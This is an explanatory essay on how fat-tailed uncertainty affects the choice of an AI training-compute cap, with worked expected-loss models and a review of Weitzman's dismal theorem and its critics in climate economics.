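# Fat-tailed catastrophe losses and how low an AI compute cap should be

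## Choosing a compute cap by expected loss

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation that anyone may use to train one AI model. Several groups have proposed international treaties centered on such a cap, to keep developers from building an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The cap must be low enough to help prevent a catastrophe, but not so low that the world gives up useful AI for little extra safety. The standard method in decision theory is to multiply the probability of catastrophe under each possible cap by the damage it would do, add the value of the AI that the world would forgo, and choose the cap with the smallest total.

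If a catastrophe's damage is large enough and its probability falls only slowly as the cap is lowered, the total expected loss can be smallest with a cap near zero, which amounts to a ban on training AI. The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar pattern in climate policy, now known as the dismal theorem. Whether to act on such an extreme result depends a good deal on which assumption produced it.

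### What the cap would limit

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. (FLOP/s measures a chip's speed.) Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model past 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would therefore affect only the biggest developers.

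Some laws already set compute thresholds, but these trigger extra duties rather than a ban. The European Union's AI Act applies such duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them attach obligations to training compute and none to inference (running a finished model). A cap is much blunter because it bans all training above the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a strict limit. Two set it at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25, and one, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at 10^24.

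Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes what states would have to do to enforce a prohibition. They would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip from the factory, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and inspect one another. The prohibition would stop training but let people keep using existing models. This is because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a handful, and no state can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

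### Why training computation stands in for danger

A compute cap is a proxy for what MIRI would rather limit, which is an AI system's capabilities. Developers learn those only after training the system, when it may be too late to contain it, but they can know the FLOP count beforehand. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that it is quantifiable, and that outsiders can verify it.

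They also call it an imperfect proxy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that capability is an imperfect guide to risk and compute is a less direct one, so a compute threshold should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A cap determines this for every run below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports Hooker's view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and lists ways to get more capability from the same training compute. A developer can let a model reason for longer when people use it, train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or fine-tune an existing model, usually with less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

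Algorithmic progress also loosens a cap fixed in FLOP. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Unless the treaty also slows algorithmic research, this has the same effect as raising the cap by about 0.5 to 1.8 orders of magnitude a year.

These objections are sound, and a FLOP count should not be read as a measure of danger. But they are a weaker case against having any cap, because the better measure comes too late to prevent anything. They mainly reduce how confident we can be in any particular number. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system requires. On the similar question of how much compute it takes to train a transformative AI system, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a range of 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP from a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. The numbers in that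 forecast are out of date, but the width of the range, eight orders of magnitude, still shows how unsure people in this field are.

Whoever sets the cap therefore needs to consider, for each possible cap, the probability that a catastrophe happens even though everyone stays under it. How quickly that probability falls as the cap is lowered matters more to the choice of cap than almost anything else.

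### Thin and fat tails

Statisticians call the far end of a probability distribution its tail. In a thin tail, the probability of an outcome falls exponentially or faster as the outcome becomes more extreme, while in a fat tail it falls more slowly. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates the difference with body weight and wealth. No one weighs as much as ten average adults, so no individual makes a noticeable difference to the total weight of a large crowd. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined, so one person may account for most of a large group's total wealth. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the general point that in fat-tailed domains, rare events largely determine the properties of the whole.

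Records offer another test of whether a tail is thin or fat, which Conte and Kelly (2021) apply to sport and storms in *Understanding the Improbable*. A new record in the 100-metre dash usually beats the old one by very little, which is typical of a thin tail. Hurricane damage is different. Conte and Kelly fitted a normal distribution, the thin-tailed bell curve, to the damage from US hurricanes. Under that curve, only one storm in a hundred should cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 had done so. The gap between thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions also widens further from the mean. An event more than three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.13% under the bell curve and 1.5% under one common fat-tailed distribution.

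Usage varies a little. Conte and Kelly call a tail "fat" if it eventually falls as a power of the outcome, such as one over its square, and "heavy" if it lies between a power and an exponential. The fat tail in the example below also meets their definition of "fat".

The uncertain quantity in setting a compute cap is how far below today's largest training runs the danger begins. If that uncertainty has a thin tail, each further tightening of the cap removes most of the remaining risk, whereas a fat tail leaves appreciable risk even after repeated tightening.

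### The example model

Let d be the number of tenfold steps by which the cap lies below 10^26 FLOP. A cap at 10^26 has d = 0, a cap at 10^24 has d = 2, and at d = 26 the cap is a single operation. Each step costs 1 unit, in AI that the world does without. A catastrophe costs D units. If p(d) is the probability that a catastrophe happens under a cap d steps down, the total to minimise is

L(d) = d + D × p(d).

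The expected loss is each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The model has two versions, which differ only in the tail.

Thin-tailed: p(d) = 0.1 × 10^(−d)

Fat-tailed: p(d) = 0.1 / (1 + d)^2

Both start from a 10% chance of catastrophe with the cap at 10^26. All these numbers are illustrative and show how the answer changes when one assumption changes. Nobody has measured them, and no real cap follows from them.

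With D set at 1,000 units, the arithmetic looks like this.

| Steps down (d) | Cap in FLOP | Probability, thin | Probability, fat | Expected loss, thin | Expected loss, fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 1% | 2.5% | 11 | 26 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 10^23 | 0.01% | 0.63% | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 10^22 | 0.001% | 0.40% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
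| 5 | 10^21 | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 10^20 | 0.00001% | 0.20% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 26 | 1 | practically zero | 0.014% | 26.0 | 26.1 |

In the thin-tailed column, the total is lowest between two and three steps. Each further step adds a full unit to the total and removes almost nothing from it, because hardly any risk is left. In the fat-tailed column, the total is lowest near five steps, where it is still more than twice the thin-tailed minimum.

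The marginal risk reduction is the fall in the probability of catastrophe from tightening the cap by one more step. Another step is worthwhile as long as this reduction times D, the loss from a catastrophe, exceeds the cost of the step. The two are equal at the best cap, which can be found with a little calculus.

In the thin-tailed version the probability falls at a rate of 0.1 × ln(10) × 10^(−d) per step, or about 0.23 × 10^(−d). Multiplying by D and setting the result equal to 1 gives 10^d = 0.23D, and so

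d = log10(0.23D).

In the fat-tailed version the rate is 0.2 / (1 + d)^3. The same condition gives (1 + d)^3 = 0.2D, and so

1 + d = (0.2D)^(1/3).

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Best cap, thin tail | Best cap, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 2.4 steps down (about 4 × 10^23 FLOP) | 4.8 steps down (about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP) |
| 10^6 | 5.4 steps down (about 4 × 10^20 FLOP) | 57.5 steps down (total ban) |
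| 10^9 | 8.4 steps down (about 4 × 10^17 FLOP) | 584 steps down (total ban) |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP can be lowered by only 26 tenfold steps before it reaches a single operation. An optimum at 57.5 steps therefore means the expected loss is still falling at that point, so the best available choice is to forbid all training.

A large loss lowers the cap only slowly unless the tail is also fat. With a thin tail, making the catastrophe ten times worse lowers the cap by exactly one step, and D would have to exceed 4 × 10^26 before a total ban became optimal. With a fat tail, the same tenfold increase more than doubles 1 + d, and a total ban becomes optimal when D is only about 100,000.

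Assuming a lower starting risk does not help much either. If the chance of catastrophe at 10^26 FLOP is 1% instead of 10%, and D is a million, the thin-tailed optimum rises by one step, to 4.4. The fat-tailed optimum moves from 57.5 to 26.1 steps, which is still a total ban.

### How much weight the assumptions can bear

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so D is the loss from a catastrophe divided by the loss from giving up one tenfold step of compute. If giving up one step costs, for example, 1% of a year's world output, then a D of 1,000 equals ten years of output and a D of a million equals 10,000 years. The larger figure is not absurd for human extinction, but it depends mainly on counting future generations.

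The example assumes that equal multiples of compute bring similar gains, and some evidence supports this. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do realistic work tasks, some unaided and the rest with one of 13 language models. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute went with a 6.3% cut in the time a task took, which roughly fits the assumption. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) take a compatible view of benchmark scores, which they think reflect an underlying capability that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

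They also show that the value of more compute depends on how performance is measured. In their example, a software engineer who wants a coding agent to be accurate on jobs of a fixed length gains very little from more compute once accuracy nears 100%, while one who wants it to take on ever longer jobs keeps gaining. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) fits the length of task that models can handle against their training compute and finds that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the length by a roughly constant factor, over about four such increases. Anyone who values AI by the hours of work it can take over therefore loses most from the first tenfold cut in compute and less from each one after. When later cuts lose less value, a fat tail pushes the best cap even lower. If each cut lost half as much value as the one before, the fat-tailed version would already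 lead to a total ban at a D of 1,000.

The burden of each further step down in the cap surely rises again near the bottom of the range. MIRI would begin monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, a level it chose partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident, and the fat-tailed optimum for a D of 1,000 is below that. Lower caps are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could find most undisguised facilities with 10,000 or more H100-class chips, mainly by satellite, but that detection gets much worse below that size. The model assumes the same burden for each of 26 steps, which evidence from only four steps cannot support. Later changes to the model can relax this simplification.

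The tail itself is harder to estimate. It is reasonable to expect the risk to fall slowly, because better algorithms, longer reasoning at the time of use and undetected clusters all leave some danger under a tight cap. But Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and none of them has caused a catastrophe. This suggests that the risk under a cap three steps down is small, at least with the methods of the time, though better methods could get more from the same compute.

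Neither consideration extends to the very low caps that produce the extreme result. At d = 20 the cap would be a million FLOP, less than a phone performs in a millisecond. The fat-tailed formula still puts the chance of catastrophe there at about 1 in 4,400, a figure nobody has grounds for. With D at a million, that probability contributes 227 units of expected loss, compared with 20 for all the tightening so far. Unsupported probabilities like this one are why the calculation ends in a total ban.

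### A tail can be fat in FLOP and thin in steps

The labels "thin" and "fat" depend on the unit, which in the example is a tenfold step. If we instead use the factor x by which the cap undercuts 10^26 FLOP, so that x = 10^d, the thin-tailed probability becomes 0.1/x, and halving the permitted FLOP halves the risk. This is a power law, which is a fat tail by Conte and Kelly's definition, and it is so fat that the average of x is infinite. The fat-tailed version becomes 0.1 / (1 + log10 x)^2, which falls more slowly than any negative power of x.

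Measuring in compute instead of steps doesn't change the best cap, because the units change for both the risk and the cost: d steps at 1 unit each are the same as log10 x units. The best cap depends on how fast the risk falls compared with how fast the cost rises along the same scale. A power law in compute therefore doesn't imply that the losses have a fat tail or that the cap should be near zero. The thin-tailed version also follows a power law in compute, and with D at 1,000 it puts the cap at 4 × 10^23 FLOP, well within the range of models that developers have already trained.

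### Large losses, infinite losses and slow-falling risk

Discussions of catastrophe tend to run together three claims that do different things to a cap.

A very large loss means that D is a large finite number. As the thin-tailed version shows, increasing D alone lowers the cap by one step for every factor of ten, and the cap stays well above zero for any value of D that people seriously propose.

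The method stops working if the loss D is treated as infinite. An infinite D times any probability above zero is infinite, so every cap that leaves some risk has the same infinite expected loss, and the formula cannot rank a strict cap above a lax one. A total ban ranks higher only if it brings the probability to exactly zero, and then it does so however much it costs. This argument has the same structure as Pascal's wager and does not depend on the tail of the loss distribution.

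The claim that the probability falls slowly concerns p(d), not the loss D, and it has little effect on the cap when D is small. With D at 10, the fat-tailed optimum is 0.26 steps down and the thin-tailed one is 0.36. The fat tail gives the looser cap because the first bit of tightening reduces the risk less. With D at 5, the fat-tailed optimum is to leave the cap at 10^26. Slow-falling risk becomes decisive only when the loss is also large, but a D of 100,000 is enough and the loss need not be infinite. The dismal theorem also depends on combining a fat tail with a large loss, since it assumes that the worst loss can grow without limit.

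## Weitzman's dismal theorem on climate change

Most economic models of climate change in the 2000s left out very high temperatures or gave them thin-tailed probabilities, and their results favored cutting emissions gradually. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the neglected chance of extreme warming could outweigh everything else. He averaged 22 published estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and found about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for the greenhouse gases that thawing soils would release as the Earth warmed, he settled on 5% for more than 10°C and 1% for more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and "unbelievably crude". His dismal theorem describes how that kind of uncertainty affects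 an expected value.

### The price of a sure unit of future consumption

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption equals 1, and C is future consumption after climate damage. People value consumption by the formula

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η).

Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, and η is its coefficient. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is C^(−η). With η = 2, as in Weitzman's numerical examples, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, whatever the starting level.

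He then writes future consumption as a logarithm, Y = ln C. Each fall of 1 in Y leaves about 37% of the previous consumption, and Y has no lower limit. Marginal utility becomes e^(−ηY), which rises exponentially as Y falls. The amount of present consumption that people should give up for one extra unit in the future, delivered for certain, is

E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)],

where β discounts the future for being the future. If E[M] is 3, a sure unit later is worth three units now.

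If Y follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is finite:

E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

The price is very sensitive to the spread s, though. With η = 2, raising s from 1 to 2 multiplies the price by about 400, and raising s from 2 to 3 multiplies it by another 22,000.

### Learning the spread from a finite record

Nobody knows the value of s, which in the climate setting stands for something like climate sensitivity, a multiplier that turns emissions into warming and warming into lost consumption. Weitzman supposes that people learn about s from n past observations of Y, each of which stands very loosely for one scientific or economic study. Their belief about s before seeing any data is proportional to s^(−k). He chose this family because it does not depend on the unit used to measure s. A larger k means stronger prior knowledge that large spreads are unlikely.

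Every candidate value of s implies its own bell curve for the future. The forecast is the average of all these curves, each weighted by how plausible its s is in light of the data. This average has a different shape, known as the Student-t distribution:

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (nν)]^(−(n+k)/2),

where ν is the variance of the sample. Near the middle it looks almost exactly like a bell curve. Far from the middle the narrow curves contribute next to nothing, and the forecast consists almost entirely of the few implausibly wide ones. The density there falls only as the power |y|^(−(n+k)). More studies raise the exponent, but no finite number of them turns a power into an exponential.

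Dethier explains in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that an analyst who uses the best-fitting bell curve treats an estimate as known. Allowing for possible error in that estimate gives a t distribution instead.

Both parts of the argument predate the theorem. Michael Schwarz proved the power-law tail result in a 1999 Stanford dissertation. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that under constant relative risk aversion, small changes in the distribution or in prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. Weitzman credits both authors. His contribution was to combine the two results and work out what they meant for climate policy.

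### Why the expected value diverges

E[M] is the sum, over all outcomes, of marginal utility times probability density. Let x = −Y, so that consumption is e^(−x) and a larger x is worse. For η = 2, the table below compares a bell curve, whose density falls as e^(−x²/2), with an illustrative fat tail, whose density falls as x^(−10). It leaves out constant factors.

| x | Consumption left | Marginal utility | Product, bell curve | Product, power law |
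|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 55 | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5 × 10^8 | 10^(−13) | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 2 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^(−70) | 23,000 |

The sum is finite under the bell curve, where the products shrink towards zero, but infinite under the power law, where they shrink until x = 5 and then grow without limit. With a general exponent m, the products start to grow at x = m/η. More data raises m and moves that point further out. At m = 100 it is at x = 50, where consumption is about 2 × 10^(−22) of today's level.

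Weitzman's proof uses the same comparison of growth rates and does not need a bell curve. At any fixed bad draw, such as one standard deviation below the mean, marginal utility grows as e^(ηs) as s increases, while the weight on s falls only as s^(−(n+k)), so their product grows without limit. This holds even if each curve has a finite range, because the range widens with s. It also holds for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

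The prior is the weak spot in the argument. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sees no good reason to think that consumption growth has a scale parameter of this kind. He also notes that the principle of maximum entropy, another common way to express ignorance, gives a prior that falls exponentially in s, which removes the forecast's power-law tail. E[M] is still infinite under this prior, because with η = 2 the price for a given s is proportional to exp(2s²), which grows faster than any simple exponential. E[M] is finite only if the prior rules out large s completely or falls at least as fast as a fairly narrow bell curve.

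### A lower limit on consumption

An infinite price gives no guidance, so Weitzman adds a level c_min below which consumption cannot fall. He describes it as the analogue of starvation. Utility is zero at death, and above the limit, with η = 2, it is

U(C) = 1/c_min − 1/C.

He ties the limit to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. Someone who wants $10,000 to accept an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of death has a value of statistical life of $10 million. Weitzman's parameter λ is this rate as a multiple of consumption per person. It equals the utility that death would take away, divided by marginal utility. At present consumption that comes to 1/c_min − 1, and so

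c_min = 1 / (1 + λ).

For other values of η above 1, the formula is c_min = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

Studies of ordinary workplace and consumer risks suggest a λ of about 100, which puts the limit at 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thinks the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, must be higher. He uses a λ of 1,000 as an example, which puts the limit at 0.1%.

The dismal theorem is a limit in this parameter. For any n and k,

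E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞.

For any fixed λ, the price is finite and converges to its true value as data accumulate. But for any fixed amount of data, a large enough λ can make the price arbitrarily high. The highest marginal utility the model allows is (1 + λ)², which is about 10,000 when λ is 100 and about a million when λ is 1,000.

How much this matters depends on how λ compares with n + k. A λ of 1,000 stops consumption at x = 6.9. With the tenth-power tail in the table, the products have begun to rise by then. If the exponent is 100, they are still far from rising, and ignoring the far tail, as is usual, does little harm.

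Weitzman also gives a numerical example that has attracted attention for the size of its result. If λ is 1,000 and a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5%, people should give up to about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. Being alive at present consumption gives 1,000 units of utility, so a 0.5% chance of death lowers expected utility by 5 units. With present consumption set to 1, utility at consumption C is 1,001 − 1/C, which drops by 5 units when C falls to one sixth.

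For a catastrophe of probability p, the share they should give up is pλ / (1 + pλ). If λ is 100, the share is 33% instead of 83%, and if λ is 10,000, it is 98%. Weitzman says λ can be estimated to within a factor of ten at best, so the example supports almost any large share. The example also has no fat tail, because the catastrophe is a single event with a known probability, and the 83% depends only on p and λ.

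### What Weitzman concluded

Weitzman describes one version of the model in which willingness to pay approaches 100% of consumption, but immediately adds that this is no reason to spend that much on the climate. He asks whether the principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and says he does not know the full answer to this or to several other questions the theorem raises.

Weitzman's recommendations are modest. He wants more caution about emissions but names no target. He would shift research effort from studying the most likely outcomes to studying the extreme ones, and he wants serious study of geoengineering as an emergency measure. He puts the burden of proof on modellers who leave out the tail.

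Weitzman objects most firmly to probability floors, which set a small probability to exactly zero because it is imprecise. He finds this "arbitrary and problematic", since under a fat tail the result depends on where the analyst makes the cut. The climate economist Nordhaus, who stresses that the theorem needs strong risk aversion as well as fat tails, responded to the same ignorance by leaving such outcomes out. Dethier argues that neither data nor economic theory can settle this dispute, because it is about which possibilities should count when governments make policy.

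Weitzman names a few other threats to which the theorem might apply: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (a hypothetical form of matter), pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation. He ranks them by how much people know about them. Asteroids have a high n because astronomers have a long record of their orbits and impacts. Genetically modified crops have a high k because countless mutations have already occurred in nature, and the wild types that survived are hard to outcompete. He rates climate change low on both n and k. He does not assess runaway computers this way.

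Dethier points out that the existence of many threats weakens the case for spending heavily on any one of them. Removing a 1% risk of climate catastrophe is worth less if something else is likely to destroy civilisation anyway. The same applies to a compute cap, whose benefit depends on the world surviving its other risks.

### The restatements of 2011 and 2013

Critics concentrated on the theorem's infinite result. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the infinity a "side show" and said the real problem was that the results are not robust. He argued that they depend on how fast probabilities fall in the far tail compared with how fast damages rise. To show how little the available evidence reveals about this, he fitted a bell curve and a power law to the same median climate sensitivity of 3°C and the same 15% chance of at least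 4.5°C. The power law gives a 6% chance of at least 6°C, and the bell curve gives 2%. For at least 10°C, they give 1.4% and 0.00007%, which differ by a factor of about 20,000.

In the same article, Weitzman estimated how much people should pay to avoid a climate catastrophe. He valued a statistical life in the United States at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million, his fat-tailed curve gave about a 1-in-20 chance of 10°C of warming. If that warming killed everyone, each person should pay about one-twentieth of 200 years' income, or ten years' income, to avoid it. He called this estimate "extraordinarily nonrobust", and it leaves out discounting and any value humanity has beyond its present members.

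Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, reduced the model to two possible futures. One is the expected future. The other is a catastrophe with probability p that leaves consumption at e^(−x). The amount that society should pay to prevent one more unit of emissions is then proportional to

(1 − p) × C^(1−η) + p × e^((η−1)x),

where C is consumption in the expected future. With η = 2 and C = 1, a 1% chance of falling to 1% of normal consumption doubles this amount, and a 1% chance of falling to 0.1% multiplies it by eleven. If p falls only as a power of x, the amount grows without limit as x does.

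By then he called this "an absurd result" and kept the theorem only as a "cautionary tale". He wrote that fixing the worst possible x removes the infinity but makes the answer depend on the x one picks. He had also retreated from a more important claim, made in 2009, that power-law tails are "essentially unavoidable". In 2013 he asked why the probability of catastrophe should fall as a power and admitted that he had no good answer.

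### The unknown scale in a compute cap

The example model has a close counterpart to Weitzman's s. In its thin-tailed version, the probability of catastrophe under a cap set d tenfold steps below 10^26 FLOP is 0.1 × e^(−rd), with r equal to 2.3, so the probability falls tenfold with each step. The rate r measures how quickly the probability falls as the cap tightens. Its inverse, 1/r, is a scale that measures roughly how many steps below 10^26 FLOP the danger might still begin.

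Suppose now that nobody knows r, and make no other change to the model. Let beliefs about r follow the density r × e^(−r), which has an average of 2, close to the original 2.3. The forecast is the average over all values of r:

∫ 0.1 × e^(−rd) × r × e^(−r) dr = 0.1 / (1 + d)².

This is the fat-tailed version. With D at a million, the best cap is 5.4 steps down if r is known, but a total ban if r is uncertain. Giving a little weight to the possibility that tightening hardly helps is enough to cause this change, even without believing that the risk falls slowly. At 20 steps down, 92% of the remaining risk comes from values of r below 0.2, which have a probability of less than 2% under these beliefs.

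Data would thin this tail, as it does in Weitzman's model. If people had found out how far down the danger began in ten comparable cases, and the average were half a step, the probability would become 0.1 × (6 / (6 + d))^12. The best cap for a D of a million would then be 9.3 steps down, at about 5 × 10^16 FLOP.

Weitzman had 22 studies of climate sensitivity and a long record of past climates, but no AI catastrophe has been observed. The harmless models trained so far are evidence only about the first three steps down.

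Prior knowledge is a more promising answer, and it is strongest at very low compute, where the model most needs correcting. Weitzman's argument about genetically modified crops applies well here. Computers have constantly run a huge variety of million-operation programs for decades, and none has threatened humanity. This is a good reason to reject the 1-in-4,400 chance of catastrophe that the fat-tailed formula gives at 20 steps down.

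Using this knowledge means cutting the tail somewhere, and Weitzman's complaint about floors then applies again. Suppose that training runs below 10^15 FLOP, which is 11 steps down, are safe. With D at a million, the best cap in the fat-tailed version is then exactly 10^15. If the safe level is 10^18 instead, the best cap is 10^18, so the result is just the cutoff that was assumed. With D at 1,000, neither cutoff changes the best cap, because it was only 4.8 steps down without one.

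### Extinction as a single loss

The analogy with Weitzman's theorem fails because the possible losses differ in size. Weitzman's catastrophes form a continuum, in which for every disaster there is a worse and less likely one, and the infinity comes from adding up that endless series. Human extinction is a single event. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), for example, lists extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI as one scenario among several, alongside unprecedented economic growth. In the example model, the fat tail describes where danger begins, and the loss is the same size wherever that is. The expected loss from catastrophe is D × p(d), which can never exceed a tenth of D however fat the tail is.

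Extinction can be forced into Weitzman's framework by treating it as zero consumption. Under constant relative risk aversion with η of 1 or more, zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, so any positive probability of it makes expected utility minus infinity, even without a fat tail. Millner considers it absurd to imagine consumption falling to zero while the population stays the same. He prefers to calculate welfare by multiplying the number of people by the amount by which their average utility exceeds some critical level, so welfare is zero when nobody is left. The loss from extinction is then the value the future would otherwise have had, which may be enormous but is finite if the future's value is finite. Outcomes worse than extinction would bring back something like Weitzman's continuum.

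Finite losses can still lead to very low caps. If λ is measured in years of world output, it converts into D at the earlier rate of 1% of a year's output per step.

| λ | Cost of catastrophe (D) | Best cap, thin tail | Best cap, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.4 steps down | 11.6 steps down |
| 200 | 20,000 | 3.7 steps down | 14.9 steps down |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 4.4 steps down | 26.1 steps down (total ban) |

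The first two rows cover only people now alive, valued at ordinary rates for a statistical life, and even so the fat-tailed version puts the cap far below what any developer would call training. Weitzman's illustrative value for civilisation is high enough to imply a ban. His own utility function gives a slightly higher cap, because each further percent of lost output does more harm than the one before. It lowers the cap by 22 steps instead of 26, which still allows only 10,000 operations.

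The same kind of valuation looks much less extreme when applied to spending. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* argues for spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk in most of its scenarios, without placing any value on future generations. In the example model, a cap reaches extreme values more easily because there are only 26 steps, and each costs the same small amount.

Weitzman's E[M] also does not correspond to any actual policy, since it is the price of one sure extra unit of future consumption. Several critics replied that if a society could set aside a fixed amount with certainty, consumption could never fall below that amount, and a moderate sacrifice would make E[M] finite. Millner answers that no climate policy offers such certainty. He argues that the choice of policy depends on whether the expected loss is finite under each one. If it is finite under all of them, an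 ordinary optimum exists. If it is finite only under strict policies, the best policy must be at least that strict, but it need not require total sacrifice. If it is infinite under all of them, no partial sacrifice is enough.

The middle possibility would be the most useful for setting a compute cap, because it would identify a specific, strict limit. A single extinction event with a finite D cannot produce it, because the expected loss is then finite under every cap. If D is infinite, it occurs only if some cap above zero eliminates the risk.

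## Climate policy calculations with fat tails

Weitzman's theorem is about the price of a sure unit of future consumption, but governments choose policies such as carbon taxes. Several economists therefore added fat tails to models used to choose a policy. Most of them found that moderate policies were best, but for different reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to a compute cap.

### When the tail decides the policy

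Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, sorts problems by how much the far tail changes the best decision. Suppose planners are deciding how close to an earthquake fault people may build. They consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening in any year, and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the answer stays close to 100 metres, the tail is irrelevant. If it rises but settles at a larger distance, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the distance rises from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and never settles, so there is no best distance. The dismal theorem is a case of strong tail dominance.

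He also gives a simpler condition for the infinity. Suppose the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail, and let α be the coefficient of relative risk aversion (Weitzman's η). Near zero, utility is then proportional to −c^(1−α) and marginal utility to c^(−α). Multiplying each by c^k and integrating down to zero shows that expected utility is finite if k + 2 − α > 0, and expected marginal utility is finite if k + 1 − α > 0. Nordhaus works through two pairs of values for k and α.

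| α | k | k + 2 − α | Expected utility | k + 1 − α | Expected marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Finite | 0 | Infinite, but only just |
| 3.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Minus infinity | −1.5 | Infinite |

Nordhaus counts the first pair as finite on both measures. But by his own condition, its expected marginal utility is exactly on the boundary, where the sum grows without limit, though only logarithmically. He is still right that a fat tail causes an infinity only when combined with enough risk aversion. Weitzman's tail is much fatter than this one because it follows a power law in the logarithm of consumption.

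To find a realistic value of k, Nordhaus looked at output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. It fell by at least 15% in 11% of all ten-year periods. The worst case was Liberia, where it fell 89% between 1984 and 1994. His estimates of k range from about 2.3 to 4.5. If k is 3, expected marginal utility is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 4, which he considers higher than normal. National collapses are weak evidence about a global collapse, because these countries could still trade and receive aid, and they are no evidence about extinction.

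Nordhaus uses an asteroid example to criticize the utility function. Suppose that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, society should pay whether the probability of impact is 10^(−10), 10^(−20) or 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus finds this unrealistic because societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would ruin them. The asteroid case involves no tail and corresponds to an infinite D in the example model.

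### Losses that no policy can prevent

Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem contains no policy variable. The best policy is the one at which a little more effort no longer improves expected welfare. It therefore depends on how much policy changes each outcome, and an outcome can be infinitely bad without policy changing it at all. If the largest asteroids cannot be deflected, they may make the expected loss infinite, but they don't affect how much to spend on deflection.

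The example model shows this if we add a constant background risk b, the probability of catastrophe that remains however strict the cap is:

L(d) = d + D × (b + p(d)).

With D at 1,000 and b at 5%, the total at every cap rises by 50 units. In the fat-tailed version, the total at 10^26 FLOP rises from 100 to 150, and the lowest total rises from 7.8 to 57.8. The best cap is still 4.8 steps down, although most of the remaining expected loss now comes from a danger that the cap cannot reduce.

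An infinite background loss doesn't change which cap is best, as long as we compare caps outcome by outcome. A background disaster causes the same loss under a strict cap as under a lax one, so it adds nothing to the difference between them. The infinity appears only if we total the losses under each cap first and then subtract one infinite total from the other.

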